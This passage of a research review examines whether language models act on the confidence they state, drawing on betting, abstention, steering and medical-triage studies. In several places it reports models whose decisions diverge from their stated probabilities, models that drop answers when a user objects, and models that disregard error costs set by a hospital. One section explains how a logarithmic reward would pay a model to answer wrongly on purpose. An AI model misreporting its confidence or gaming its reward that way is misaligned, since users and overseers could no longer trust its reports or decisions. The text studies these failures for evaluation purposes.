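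At least the stronger models can work out the right bet, so an inability to calculate bets does not explain this. In a warm-up, the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at prices of 25% and 75% for heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount every time, and every model except Gemma always chose the right side. They did so even though the published warm-up prompt contains an error. It gives the correct Kelly bet on "No" as $13.30 instead of $40 for someone who puts the chance of heads at 15% when the market price is 25%.

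Random variation in a model's estimates could account for some of the mismatches, even if the model relies on the same underlying belief when it states a probability and when it bets. Suppose its estimates of an event's probability centre on a value 5 percentage points above the market price, with a standard deviation of 10 points, about the spread that Yamin and colleagues found in their diagnosis tasks. If the model makes one estimate when asked for a probability and another when asked to bet, the two will fall on opposite sides of the price about 43% of the time.

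But noise around a shared centre can produce a mismatch in at most half of cases on average, and some models exceeded that. Each model's bets were also stable. Their directions under the two goals had a correlation of around 85 to 90%, which would be hard to achieve if every bet rested on a fresh and very noisy estimate. Something stable seems to have guided the bets, and the probability the model stated beforehand was a poor indicator of it.

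The market price could explain small bets, but not bets on the wrong side. The model saw the price only when betting, and a sensible forecaster might treat a crowd forecast as evidence and move towards it. But a forecaster who moves part of the way from 60% towards a price of 45% still thinks the event is more likely than the price implies, and should still bet on "Yes", only less.

Pal and colleagues also checked whether well-calibrated models bet more consistently. For stated probabilities, the rank correlation between good calibration and closeness to the best bet was 0.25 for the money goal and 0.11 for logarithmic utility. For token probabilities, both correlations were negative. With seven models, these correlations are compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one, so they are mainly a reason not to assume that a calibrated model will act consistently.

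### Standing by an answer

In another of their experiments, which is closer to ordinary use, a model answers a question and a user objects, for example with "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect". A consistent model should keep its answer more often when it is more confident. The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated the rank correlation between confidence and the share of answers the model kept. A score of 1 means the share always rose with confidence, and −1 means it always fell.

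The models did better here than in the betting task. Average scores across tests of code, factual knowledge, science and mathematics were 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took confidence from token probabilities for all seven models and, for the three open ones, also from the share of 100 repeated answers that agreed with the original, so none of these scores involves a stated probability.

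The choice between those two measures can determine whether a model appears to act in line with its confidence or against it. On short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with repeated answers. On the science questions, Mistral scored −0.47 and 0.76, respectively. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistencies they report may come from poor techniques for extracting confidence.

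They also tried adding instructions to the prompt, with more success than Wang and colleagues had. Three versions of the instructions changed the open models' average scores by −0.12 to 0.24 when confidence was measured from token probabilities, and by −0.03 to 0.25 when it was measured from repeated answers. Gemma gained at least 0.22 from every version when repeated answers were used, but almost nothing when token probabilities were used.

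The first version of the study, from November 2025, included an experiment on how models revise their beliefs. The researchers gave a model some of a patient's measurements and obtained its probability of diabetes, then revealed the other measurements and obtained a new probability. They compared the new probability with the one given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They applied the rule to the model's own earlier probability and its estimates of how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. The typical gap (root-mean-square) was about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the earlier one, despite the added information.

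A model could update its probability poorly and still act in line with the result, so poor updating does not show that models fail to act on their stated confidence. The later version of the study omits the updating experiment and concentrates on actions. It adds a task with 400 trivia questions, in which the model can either answer or call a search tool that the prompt describes as reliable. The prompt tells the model to search only if unsure, so a consistent model should search more often as its confidence falls.

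### Contracts that pay for success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides evidence against a general gap between the confidence models state and the decisions they make. The researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a programming task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it failed. For each offer, the model stated its probability of success and decided whether to accept before attempting the task. It then learned the outcome of any task it had attempted, and all of this stayed in the conversation for the next offer. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

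Every model was overconfident and still put its average chance of success above 50% after repeated failures. Yet Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated. On this account, the models lost money because they acted on probabilities that were too high.

This need not conflict with RiskEval. The contracts have the same payoffs as a RiskEval question with L equal to 1, where the threshold is 50%. An overconfident model that accepts most contracts is acting on its stated probability, just as a model that answers most RiskEval questions is consistent at low penalties. The contracts do not show whether the same models would be more cautious if failure cost $10.

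The two studies also use different standards of rationality. Wang and colleagues judge each model's decisions by the announced points. Barkan and colleagues estimate a utility function for each model from its decisions and stated probabilities, then test whether its decisions fit that function. Their standard is more lenient because it can attribute a departure from the 50% threshold to the model's attitude to risk.

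By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half, which is the ideal rate, and its profits rose. Its stated probability of success fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion, and a cautious agent might refuse many contracts even if it thought success was likely. Alternatively, the failures may have lowered an internal estimate that governed the model's decisions, and the stated probability may have fallen by less than that estimate did. The acceptance rates and average probabilities fit either explanation.

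### How far the finding extends

RiskEval used models released in 2025, and its closed models were smaller versions with names such as mini, nano and Flash. The models in the betting study were of similar age or older. Barkan and colleagues included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but switched off extended reasoning so that neither could solve a task before estimating its chance of success. A more recent study by Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models were much less likely to give incompatible answers, such as stating a probability that justifies a bet but refusing the bet. GPT-5-mini's behaviour at high penalties may therefore not be typical of such models.

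Even for the models in RiskEval, the gap between stated confidence and action may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues used stated confidence as a proxy for the model's internal estimate, partly because the developers of closed models restrict access to anything else. They concede that a model's true internal probability might fit its decision to answer better than its stated one does. If GPT-5-mini states 67% but its internal estimate is much higher, answering at a penalty of 10 could be reasonable, and the error would be in the stated figure. Their data cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model does estimate 67% but ignores that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

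## The view that only the model's internals show where the number comes from

When a model's decision conflicts with its stated confidence, as in RiskEval, we cannot tell from its outputs whether it ignored that number or acted on a different estimate. Agreement between the two is just as ambiguous, because two separate processes that both work well will usually give matching results. Some researchers conclude that the only way to tell is to alter something inside the network and see which outputs change.

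A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer for every token it reads or writes. Probing trains a simple statistical model to predict something, such as the stated confidence, from the activations. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the second run's output moves toward the first's. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Probing can show only that the activations contain certain information, while patching and steering can show whether that information affects the output.

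Three papers from 2026, all led by Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, use these techniques to study confidence. Most of the interventions were done on Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of models with public weights.

### When the model forms the number

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tests two accounts. On the just-in-time account, a model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it. On the cached retrieval account, the model assesses its answer while producing it and looks up that assessment later. In the main experiments, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question, the answer it had given earlier, a line break, and then instructions to rate its confidence in words such as "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and Gemma gave its rating right after it.

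The line break matters because its activations depend only on the text up to that point, so they cannot reflect the later request for a rating. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model had already stored something relevant to its confidence.

Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, depending on the direction of steering, and worked best at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

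In the patching experiment, the researchers first replaced the activations of Gemma's answer with averages from 100 other questions, removing the information about what it had answered. On questions where its confidence rating had been high, the rating fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the line break recovered part of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the model produces the rating directly from that position.

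The activations at the line break might have stored the answer itself rather than an assessment of it. To check, the researchers moved these activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect. Because the receiving question and answer stayed the same, this is good evidence that the activations at the line break carry information about confidence.

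The case against just-in-time computation is weaker. When the researchers stopped the final colon from drawing on the question and answer, the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. But cutting the colon off from the line break made no difference either. They suggest that the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. With a much shorter prompt, cutting off the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, about twice the control rate, but left the rest unchanged. The tokens between the answer and the colon could also still draw on the answer after the request. Kumaran and colleagues describe cached retrieval as the dominant route and accept that there may be others.

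The line break had a similar role with mathematics problems, exam questions and numerical ratings, and in a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, patching and swaps gave the same result, but disrupting the line break alone did not. Information about confidence was spread across its written reasoning, so the model could draw on other places besides the line break to produce the rating.

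### More than the probability of the words

A model could produce a confidence rating with little computation by reporting how probable the words of its answer were. In Gemma, six measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, whereas a probe on the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions just before the answer, at the position where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first word, did not change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

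This evaluation was no better than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Average token probability had an AUROC of 0.75, and stated confidence had 0.71. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The same experiments show why probes alone are not enough. At several positions, probes could read confidence from the activations even though steering and patching there had no effect on the rating. By the "use" criterion, this information does not count as a belief, however well a probe can read it.

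These results are evidence that a stated confidence is more than text made up on request, but they do not show that the assessment behind it drives the model's decisions. They also concern only confidence in an answer the model has already given. In the diagnosis tasks, the model states a probability of illness with no earlier answer to assess, so it may produce the number in another way.

### Whether an internal signal changes abstention

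In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave models factual questions with four options and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to them. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. When its earlier confidence was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. The question's difficulty, its wording and the availability of relevant information on Wikipedia predicted abstention much less well.

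GPT-4o's internals are private, so the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B instead. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as the steering direction. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

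The effect is large, but part of it follows from how the researchers chose the direction. They measured confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. A direction that separates strong from weak preferences for answering should change how often the model answers, even if it is unrelated to any estimate of being right. The two groups of questions differed more in the probability of the chosen answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in the probability of abstaining (0.12 against 0.27), which is some evidence that the direction did more than push the model towards abstaining.

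The steered signal also differs from the model's stated confidence. It was derived from token probabilities, and its correlation with stated confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Even so, in GPT-4o, Gemma and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen, each measure helped to predict abstention when the other was already known. Token probabilities therefore don't account for all of the connection between stated confidence and the decision whether to abstain.

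Kumaran and colleagues propose that both measures each capture part of a richer internal state. Just before Gemma answered, its activations explained 58% of the variance in the token-based measure and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. This seems to conflict with the trivia experiments, where interventions just before the answer did not change stated confidence. The format may explain the difference, because with multiple-choice questions a model can compare all the possible answers before choosing one.

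### A number that reports how settled the answer is

A model's stated confidence could be related to its decision without mainly reflecting whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence before they knew that a decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant that a fictitious user would see it, or to abstain.

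Stated confidence predicted whether a model stood by or withheld an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC for standing by or withholding was 0.16 higher on average, across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the average difference between the two AUROCs was indistinguishable from zero.

An honest model could produce the same gap. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 60% confidence in half of its answers and 80% in the other half, and commits only to the answers at 80%. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.62, because 60% of the lower-confidence answers are right and 20% of the higher-confidence ones are wrong.

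To separate commitment from correctness, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. In the four models that did not reason at length, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a readiness to commit that does not come from evidence about the answer.

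However, a sincere mistake about what it knows would also make part of a model's stated confidence predict its decisions but not its accuracy. Suppose a model overestimates its knowledge of rivers, underestimates its knowledge of kings, and states and acts on those estimates. Its errors would predict which answers it stands by, but not which are right. The number would still be the model's estimate of being right, though a poor one. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can count as confidence and that stated confidence carries some information about the truth.

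On either interpretation, someone who reads "90%" as the chance that an answer is right will trust the answer too much. The number is a better guide to whether the model will keep its answer. This partly supports the view that the number is faithful, since faithfulness does not require accuracy.

Conversely, when Kumaran removed stated confidence from token probabilities, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63). If a model's decisions draw on that remainder, they will carry information about the truth that its stated confidence lacks. This is one way a model could fail the sufficiency test.

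Kumaran also probed the internal activations of Gemma 4 31B. Right after the model answered, before it had seen any mention of abstaining, one probe predicted its later decision about whether to abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Much of the decision therefore seems to form while the model is answering. Two forms of stated confidence and the token probabilities, combined, predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, less well than the probe did, so they leave out part of what the model is about to act on.

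In the most direct test, Kumaran took the steering direction for stated confidence and subtracted the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained to begin with. This supports the claim that an internal state behind the stated number also influences a decision. It does not show that stating the number itself has any influence, and Kumaran does not claim this.

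The result comes from one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions overlapped too much for Kumaran to separate them. In Gemma 4, steering along the part specific to token probabilities also changed abstention, so the decision to abstain depends on more than the internal state behind the stated number.

### Training a model to state better numbers

If the stated number and the decision share a source, training a model to state better numbers might improve its decisions too. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason, answer and state its confidence. The reward was 1 point for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence.

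Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected squared error is lowest when the model states p, and is then p(1 − p). The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance. Not every proper scoring rule works here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, so the model would do better by getting the question wrong on purpose.

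After training on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version trained only to answer correctly. Their accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, their calibration errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so the improvement partly carried over.

These results show that training changes the confidence a model states. They provide little evidence about its decisions, because Damani and colleagues measured the model's answers and stated confidence, not whether it would choose to abstain. The researchers suggest that the improvement carried over partly because the same network solves the problem and judges the solution. If so, the training might also affect decisions that depend on that judgement. But the reward doesn't require this, so a model could learn to state accurate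 probabilities and still answer every question.

Other researchers train the decision itself. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that confidence trained with a squared-error reward becomes a decision only when someone applies a threshold to it. They instead train a separate model for each wrong-answer penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that each of these models has only one level of caution, and proposes training a model to follow whatever confidence target it is given.

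*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward that varies with the requested threshold. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 85%. The paper notes that this rewards the model for acting on its chance of success but does not ensure that it estimates that chance accurately.

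Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried both kinds of training on OLMo 3 7B, a small open model. In one experiment the model learned when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular wording more than to compare its confidence with a threshold. A version trained at four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but adding the same instruction still made it answer questions it had been declining.

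Training the stated confidence of OLMo 3 also failed. Two of the three trained versions stated 29% for almost every answer. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Its stated confidence became useful enough for an outside rule to use in selecting which answers to keep. At a threshold of 75%, this rule scored better than abstaining on every question. But the rule made the selection, so its success does not show that Qwen's own choices had changed.

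Kumaran suggests that training may need to target the internal state that forms after an answer, since both the stated confidence and the decision seem to depend on it. Testing this would require measuring the stated confidence and the decision before and after training.

### The reply from the behavioural side

Researchers who rely on outputs mainly object that probes often need labelled data and that outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed models. The first objection applies most clearly to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026). Miao and Ungar used an answer key to find how often a model got each question right over 50 attempts, then trained a probe to predict that rate from the model's activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted stated confidence,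 and the directions the two probes used were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar found the same separation in small Llama and Mistral models, and conclude that such models internally represent when they are likely to be wrong but don't express this in their stated confidence.

The activations may instead contain signs that a question is hard, such as a rare name or a long calculation. The probe could have learned from the answer key to associate these signs with errors, even if the model doesn't use them. The geometry is also weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and even probes with perpendicular directions can give correlated readings. When Miao and Ungar steered Llama along the confidence direction, its average stated confidence on mathematics problems moved from 45% to as low as 18% or as high as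 86%. This shows that the direction controls the stated number, but not that the model uses the accuracy signal.

A probe may also learn something specific to the kind of question it was trained on. Damani and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of the version of Qwen that they had rewarded only for right answers. The probe's calibration error was 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.38 on other kinds, which is only slightly better than the 0.40 for the probabilities stated by Qwen before that training.

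This objection is weaker against interventions. Swapping activations between questions requires no answer key, and Kumaran trained the decision probe on the model's own choices. The black-box tests also need outside information, since checking sufficiency requires knowing which patients were ill. But they use it to evaluate the probabilities the model stated, while an accuracy probe uses it to construct a new estimate, which researchers then attribute to the model.

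There is no similar answer for closed models. The interventions described here used models with at most 31 billion parameters. Of the three models in the diagnosis study, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1 have public weights, so researchers with enough computing power could look for a direction that raises or lowers the stated risk of heart disease, then steer along it in the separate conversation where the model makes its diagnosis. If steering changed the stated risk but not the diagnoses, the two would depend on different internal states, even if the model had passed every test on its outputs. For GPT-5, only OpenAI or someone it gave access to could run that experiment.

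## Whether the fault lies in the probability or in the weighing of errors

Suppose a hospital tells a model that missing heart disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the decision threshold at about 9%. The model states a 30% risk for one patient and then declares him healthy. It may have based this decision on a lower estimate than the one it stated. Or it may have used the 30% but weighed the two errors differently from the hospital.

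The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the model bases its decision on the 30%, the hospital can apply its own threshold to that number and ignore the model's decision. If the decision comes from a different estimate, the number may lack information that the decision contains, and changing the threshold won't recover it.

### A model that always answers

The models that Wang and colleagues tested almost never abstained, even under extreme penalties. This does not by itself show that their stated confidence was empty. A model that always answers passes the sufficiency test whatever confidence it states, because a constant decision carries no information about the outcome. The monotonicity test makes no comparisons for such a model, because it skips any two neighbouring bins in which the model takes each action at the same rate.

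An agent could sincerely hold its stated confidence and still answer every time if it cared enough about giving an answer. At 60% confidence and a penalty of 10, answering loses 3.4 points on average, so the agent would have to value answering at more than 3.4 points. At a penalty of 100, that rises to more than 39.4 points. A simpler explanation is that the announced points don't affect its preferences. Under either explanation, answering every time is compatible with any stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether that confidence is sincere, even though it passes the sufficiency test.

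Decisions that vary are more informative, as in the experiments where stated confidence helped to predict abstention. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence still helped to predict abstention after they recalibrated it.

Users still have good reason to care when a model ignores penalties. Unusual preferences excuse a decision only when nobody has told the agent which preferences to use. If a hospital states its penalties for errors and asks the model to apply them, a model that disregards them has failed at the task, even if its probabilities are sincere.

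Some evidence suggests that this failure lies in the weighing of errors. Moon describes earlier experiments in which frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty rose, but did not maximise their reward. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value.

### Inferring the costs from the decisions

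When nobody has stated how much weight each kind of error should get, researchers can try to infer the weights from the decisions. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the same four diagnosis tasks as the sufficiency tests (structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and colic in crying infants) and the same models: GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1. They search for the weights that best explain the models' decisions, given the probabilities the models stated.

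Their cost function has three parts: a cost for a false positive (FP), one for a false negative (FN) and one for deferral (D). If the probability of disease is p, the expected cost of each action is

diagnosing disease: (1 − p) × FP

diagnosing no disease: p × FN

deferring: D

The researchers assume that decisions follow the softmax rule, with costs in place of utilities. Economists call this the logit model. The probability of an action is proportional to

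e^(−expected cost/β)

where β sets the amount of randomness.

Suppose FP is 2, FN is 6, D is 1 and β is 1. The table shows how such an agent would treat patients at two levels of risk.

| Stated probability | | Disease | No disease | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Expected cost | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.30 | Share of decisions | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 0.60 | Expected cost | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | Share of decisions | 53% | 3% | 44% |

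A researcher could calculate the costs from the probabilities and the shares alone. The natural logarithm of the ratio between the "disease" share and the "defer" share equals D − (1 − p) × FP. It rises from −0.4 at a probability of 0.30 to 0.2 at 0.60, so FP is 0.6 / 0.30 = 2, and D is 1. The ratio between the "no disease" and "defer" shares gives an FN of 6 in the same way. Real data don't fit the formula exactly, so Yamin and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which finds the costs that make the observed decisions most probable.

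This method can recover only the ratios between the costs, because doubling all three costs and β would leave every share in the table unchanged. An agent that cares twice as much is therefore indistinguishable from one that acts half as randomly. The researchers fix β at 1 and report FN/FP, which is 3 here, and D/FP, which is 0.5.

The logit formula has some independent support. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that must state its choice in a single token selects that token by this kind of rule. The paper also tests its estimator by training an open model to have two chosen levels of risk aversion in turn, and the estimator recovered both with high precision. The formula is only an approximation for replies that follow long reasoning.

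### How well the inferred costs fit

Yamin and colleagues then calculate a consistency score, the percentage of decisions that match the best action given the stated probability and the inferred costs. In the worked example, the best action is "no disease" below a probability of about 0.17, "disease" above 0.50 and deferral in between.

These are the scores for the baseline prompt, which mentions no costs.

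| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.7% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 98.6% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 84.3% | 60.8% | 73.3% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 | 49.5% | 60.3% | 60.1% | 75.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5% | 62.5% | 61.1% | 93.4% | 73.1% |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the costs are wrong. The agent in the worked example follows the logit model exactly, yet only 47% of its decisions at a probability of 0.30 match the best action. Random variation in the stated probabilities lowers the score further.

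A high score can also mislead, because a model that deferred for every patient would score 100% with a deferral cost of zero. Under the baseline prompt, several of the inferred D/FP ratios were near zero because the models almost always deferred. This may explain the 98.6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes.

The wording of the prompt may have encouraged deferral. A model asked whether it can decide could answer "No" because the description is short, without considering what would happen to the patient. The inferred penalty for deferral would then reflect how the model interprets the question more than how it values further tests.

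### The costs that models recommend

The researchers also asked each model directly how much weight it gave each outcome, once for the condition in general and once for individual patients. In their answers, all the models gave missed disease more weight relative to false positives (a higher FN/FP ratio) than their decisions implied. GPT-5's stated D/FP ratios were also higher than its decisions implied, at both reasoning levels.

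The next table compares how well different weightings of errors and different prompts account for the models' decisions, averaged over the four tasks. The first two columns of scores use the weightings that the models gave. The others use weightings inferred from decisions, fitted separately for each prompt.

| Model | Costs given in general | Costs given per patient | Baseline | Own probability shown | True probability shown | Target costs stated |
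|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama 4 | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

The costs Llama 4 gave for individual patients explained its decisions almost as well as the inferred costs did. The gap was large for the other models. On diabetes, the costs GPT-5 gave with minimal reasoning predicted none of its decisions correctly.

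Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. But they asked models how heavily each type of error should count relative to the other, in one version for the design of a clinical decision support system. Their results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that the weights a model recommends predict its decisions poorly. A doctor could sincerely recommend that a hospital weigh a missed disease ten times as heavily as a false alarm and still decide less cautiously in practice. To find out whether a model can describe the weights it actually applies, researchers would have to ask it about its own decisions.

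The comparison also favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted these costs to the same decisions the costs had to explain. But that advantage is unlikely to explain a gap of 58 percentage points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

### Telling the model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues also put target costs into the decision prompt and inferred the costs again from the new decisions. They measured how far the ratios had moved towards the target on a logarithmic scale. If a model's FN/FP ratio is 2 at baseline and the target is 8, reaching 4 is halfway. A move of 80% to 120% of the distance counts as on target, which here means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

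The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to move them by the right amount, and it moved them the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it moved them the wrong way in 25% of settings and was the most likely of the models to move them too little. Llama 4 was the most likely to move them too far, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most likely to move them the wrong way. Wrong-way movements were more common for FN/FP than for D/FP, so models had more trouble balancing the two diagnostic errors than weighing deferral against a false positive.

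The consistency scores for stated costs, all between 73% and 78%, compare decisions with the costs inferred after prompting. Those inferred costs may be far from the target, so the scores don't measure how closely decisions follow the stated costs.

The researchers next tested whether probabilities and costs work as separate parts of a decision. For each set of target costs, they calculated how much a model's losses would fall if it kept its stated probabilities and fully adopted the target. The predicted reductions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. When the researchers replaced the target costs with the costs inferred after prompting, the correlation rose to 0.91. They conclude that most of the prediction error came from models adopting the target imperfectly.

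That would mean much of the fault lies in the weighing of errors. However, the second prediction uses error weights fitted to the same decisions whose losses it predicts, so some of the increase was to be expected. The first correlation is better evidence, but it is moderate.

### Showing the model a probability

In another version of the experiment, the decision prompt included the probability that the model had stated in a separate conversation. The models deferred less, and the inferred weights on errors changed substantially. Repeating the probability should have changed little if the models were already basing their decisions on it. In all four tasks, every decision by GPT-5 with high reasoning matched a single rule applied to the probability it saw.

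This is good evidence that most of these models can use a probability given in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they ignored their own estimates at baseline. A model's stated probability varies between conversations, so the number researchers used to predict a baseline decision could differ from the estimate behind that decision. Putting a number in the prompt removes this mismatch, which would raise the consistency score even if the model made decisions the same way as before.

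The prompt also says that the probability "has been estimated" without identifying it as the model's own estimate, so a model could take it for a test result or another doctor's opinion. Two sources that agree justify a diagnosis better than one, so a sensible agent might defer less.

A smaller detail, the example of the reply format at the end of each prompt, could have had a similar effect. In the baseline prompt, the example answer to whether the model can decide is "No", while in the versions with a probability or with costs it is "Yes". Some of the shift away from deferral may come from models copying the example. Running the baseline prompt with the "Yes" example would show how much.

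For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on diabetes, seeing its own probability lowered consistency from 98.6% to 72.0%. If the model had been deferring almost every time before, its decisions became more varied, and so harder to predict.

Yamin and colleagues also gave the models the true probability, estimated from patient records or from a statistical model built by a medical expert. They predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it used the better probability but kept weighing errors as it had at baseline. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of −0.26. When the prediction also used the error weights inferred from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. They conclude that supplying a probability changes a model's effective preferences, meaning how it weighs errors, as well as its information.

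### A dispute about emergency triage

In a test by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, the consumer product ChatGPT Health sent only 48% of patients with clear emergencies to an emergency department, and about 10% of the patients who didn't need to go. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, argue that much of the problem was how the product weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, rather than a failure to recognise emergencies.

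The researchers gave the same cases to several models, including GPT-5-mini, which the product reportedly used. In one conversation they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another they asked whether the patient should seek it. The stated probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99 for the four main models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

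That result only partly supports their argument. A model that lowers its threshold refers more patients of every kind, so unnecessary referrals should normally rise too. Catching more emergencies without more unnecessary referrals suggests that the model also began to apply its estimates more consistently. The researchers themselves found that the product caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same rate of false alarms, and weighing the errors differently cannot close that gap.

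The 64 emergencies in the main comparison are versions of only about four distinct cases, each repeated 16 times with details such as the patient's race and sex changed. In a larger set that also counted uncertain cases as emergencies, the same instructions raised the share caught by about 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals. The researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly because it had instructions that OpenAI hasn't published.

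The study also bears on whether models in RiskEval ignored penalties because they could not convert them into a threshold. In the triage tasks, results were much the same whether the prompt stated the threshold or the costs. Models with reasoning switched off generally kept to a narrow range of low thresholds even when the prompt named a much higher one, so conversion can't have been their only difficulty.

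### Taking the stated probability on trust

Every estimate of how a model weighs errors assumes that its stated probability is its belief, which is what the tests of faithfulness are supposed to check. If the stated probability differs from the belief, the estimate will be wrong. For example, a model that halved every probability before stating it would seem to give a missed disease more weight than it does.

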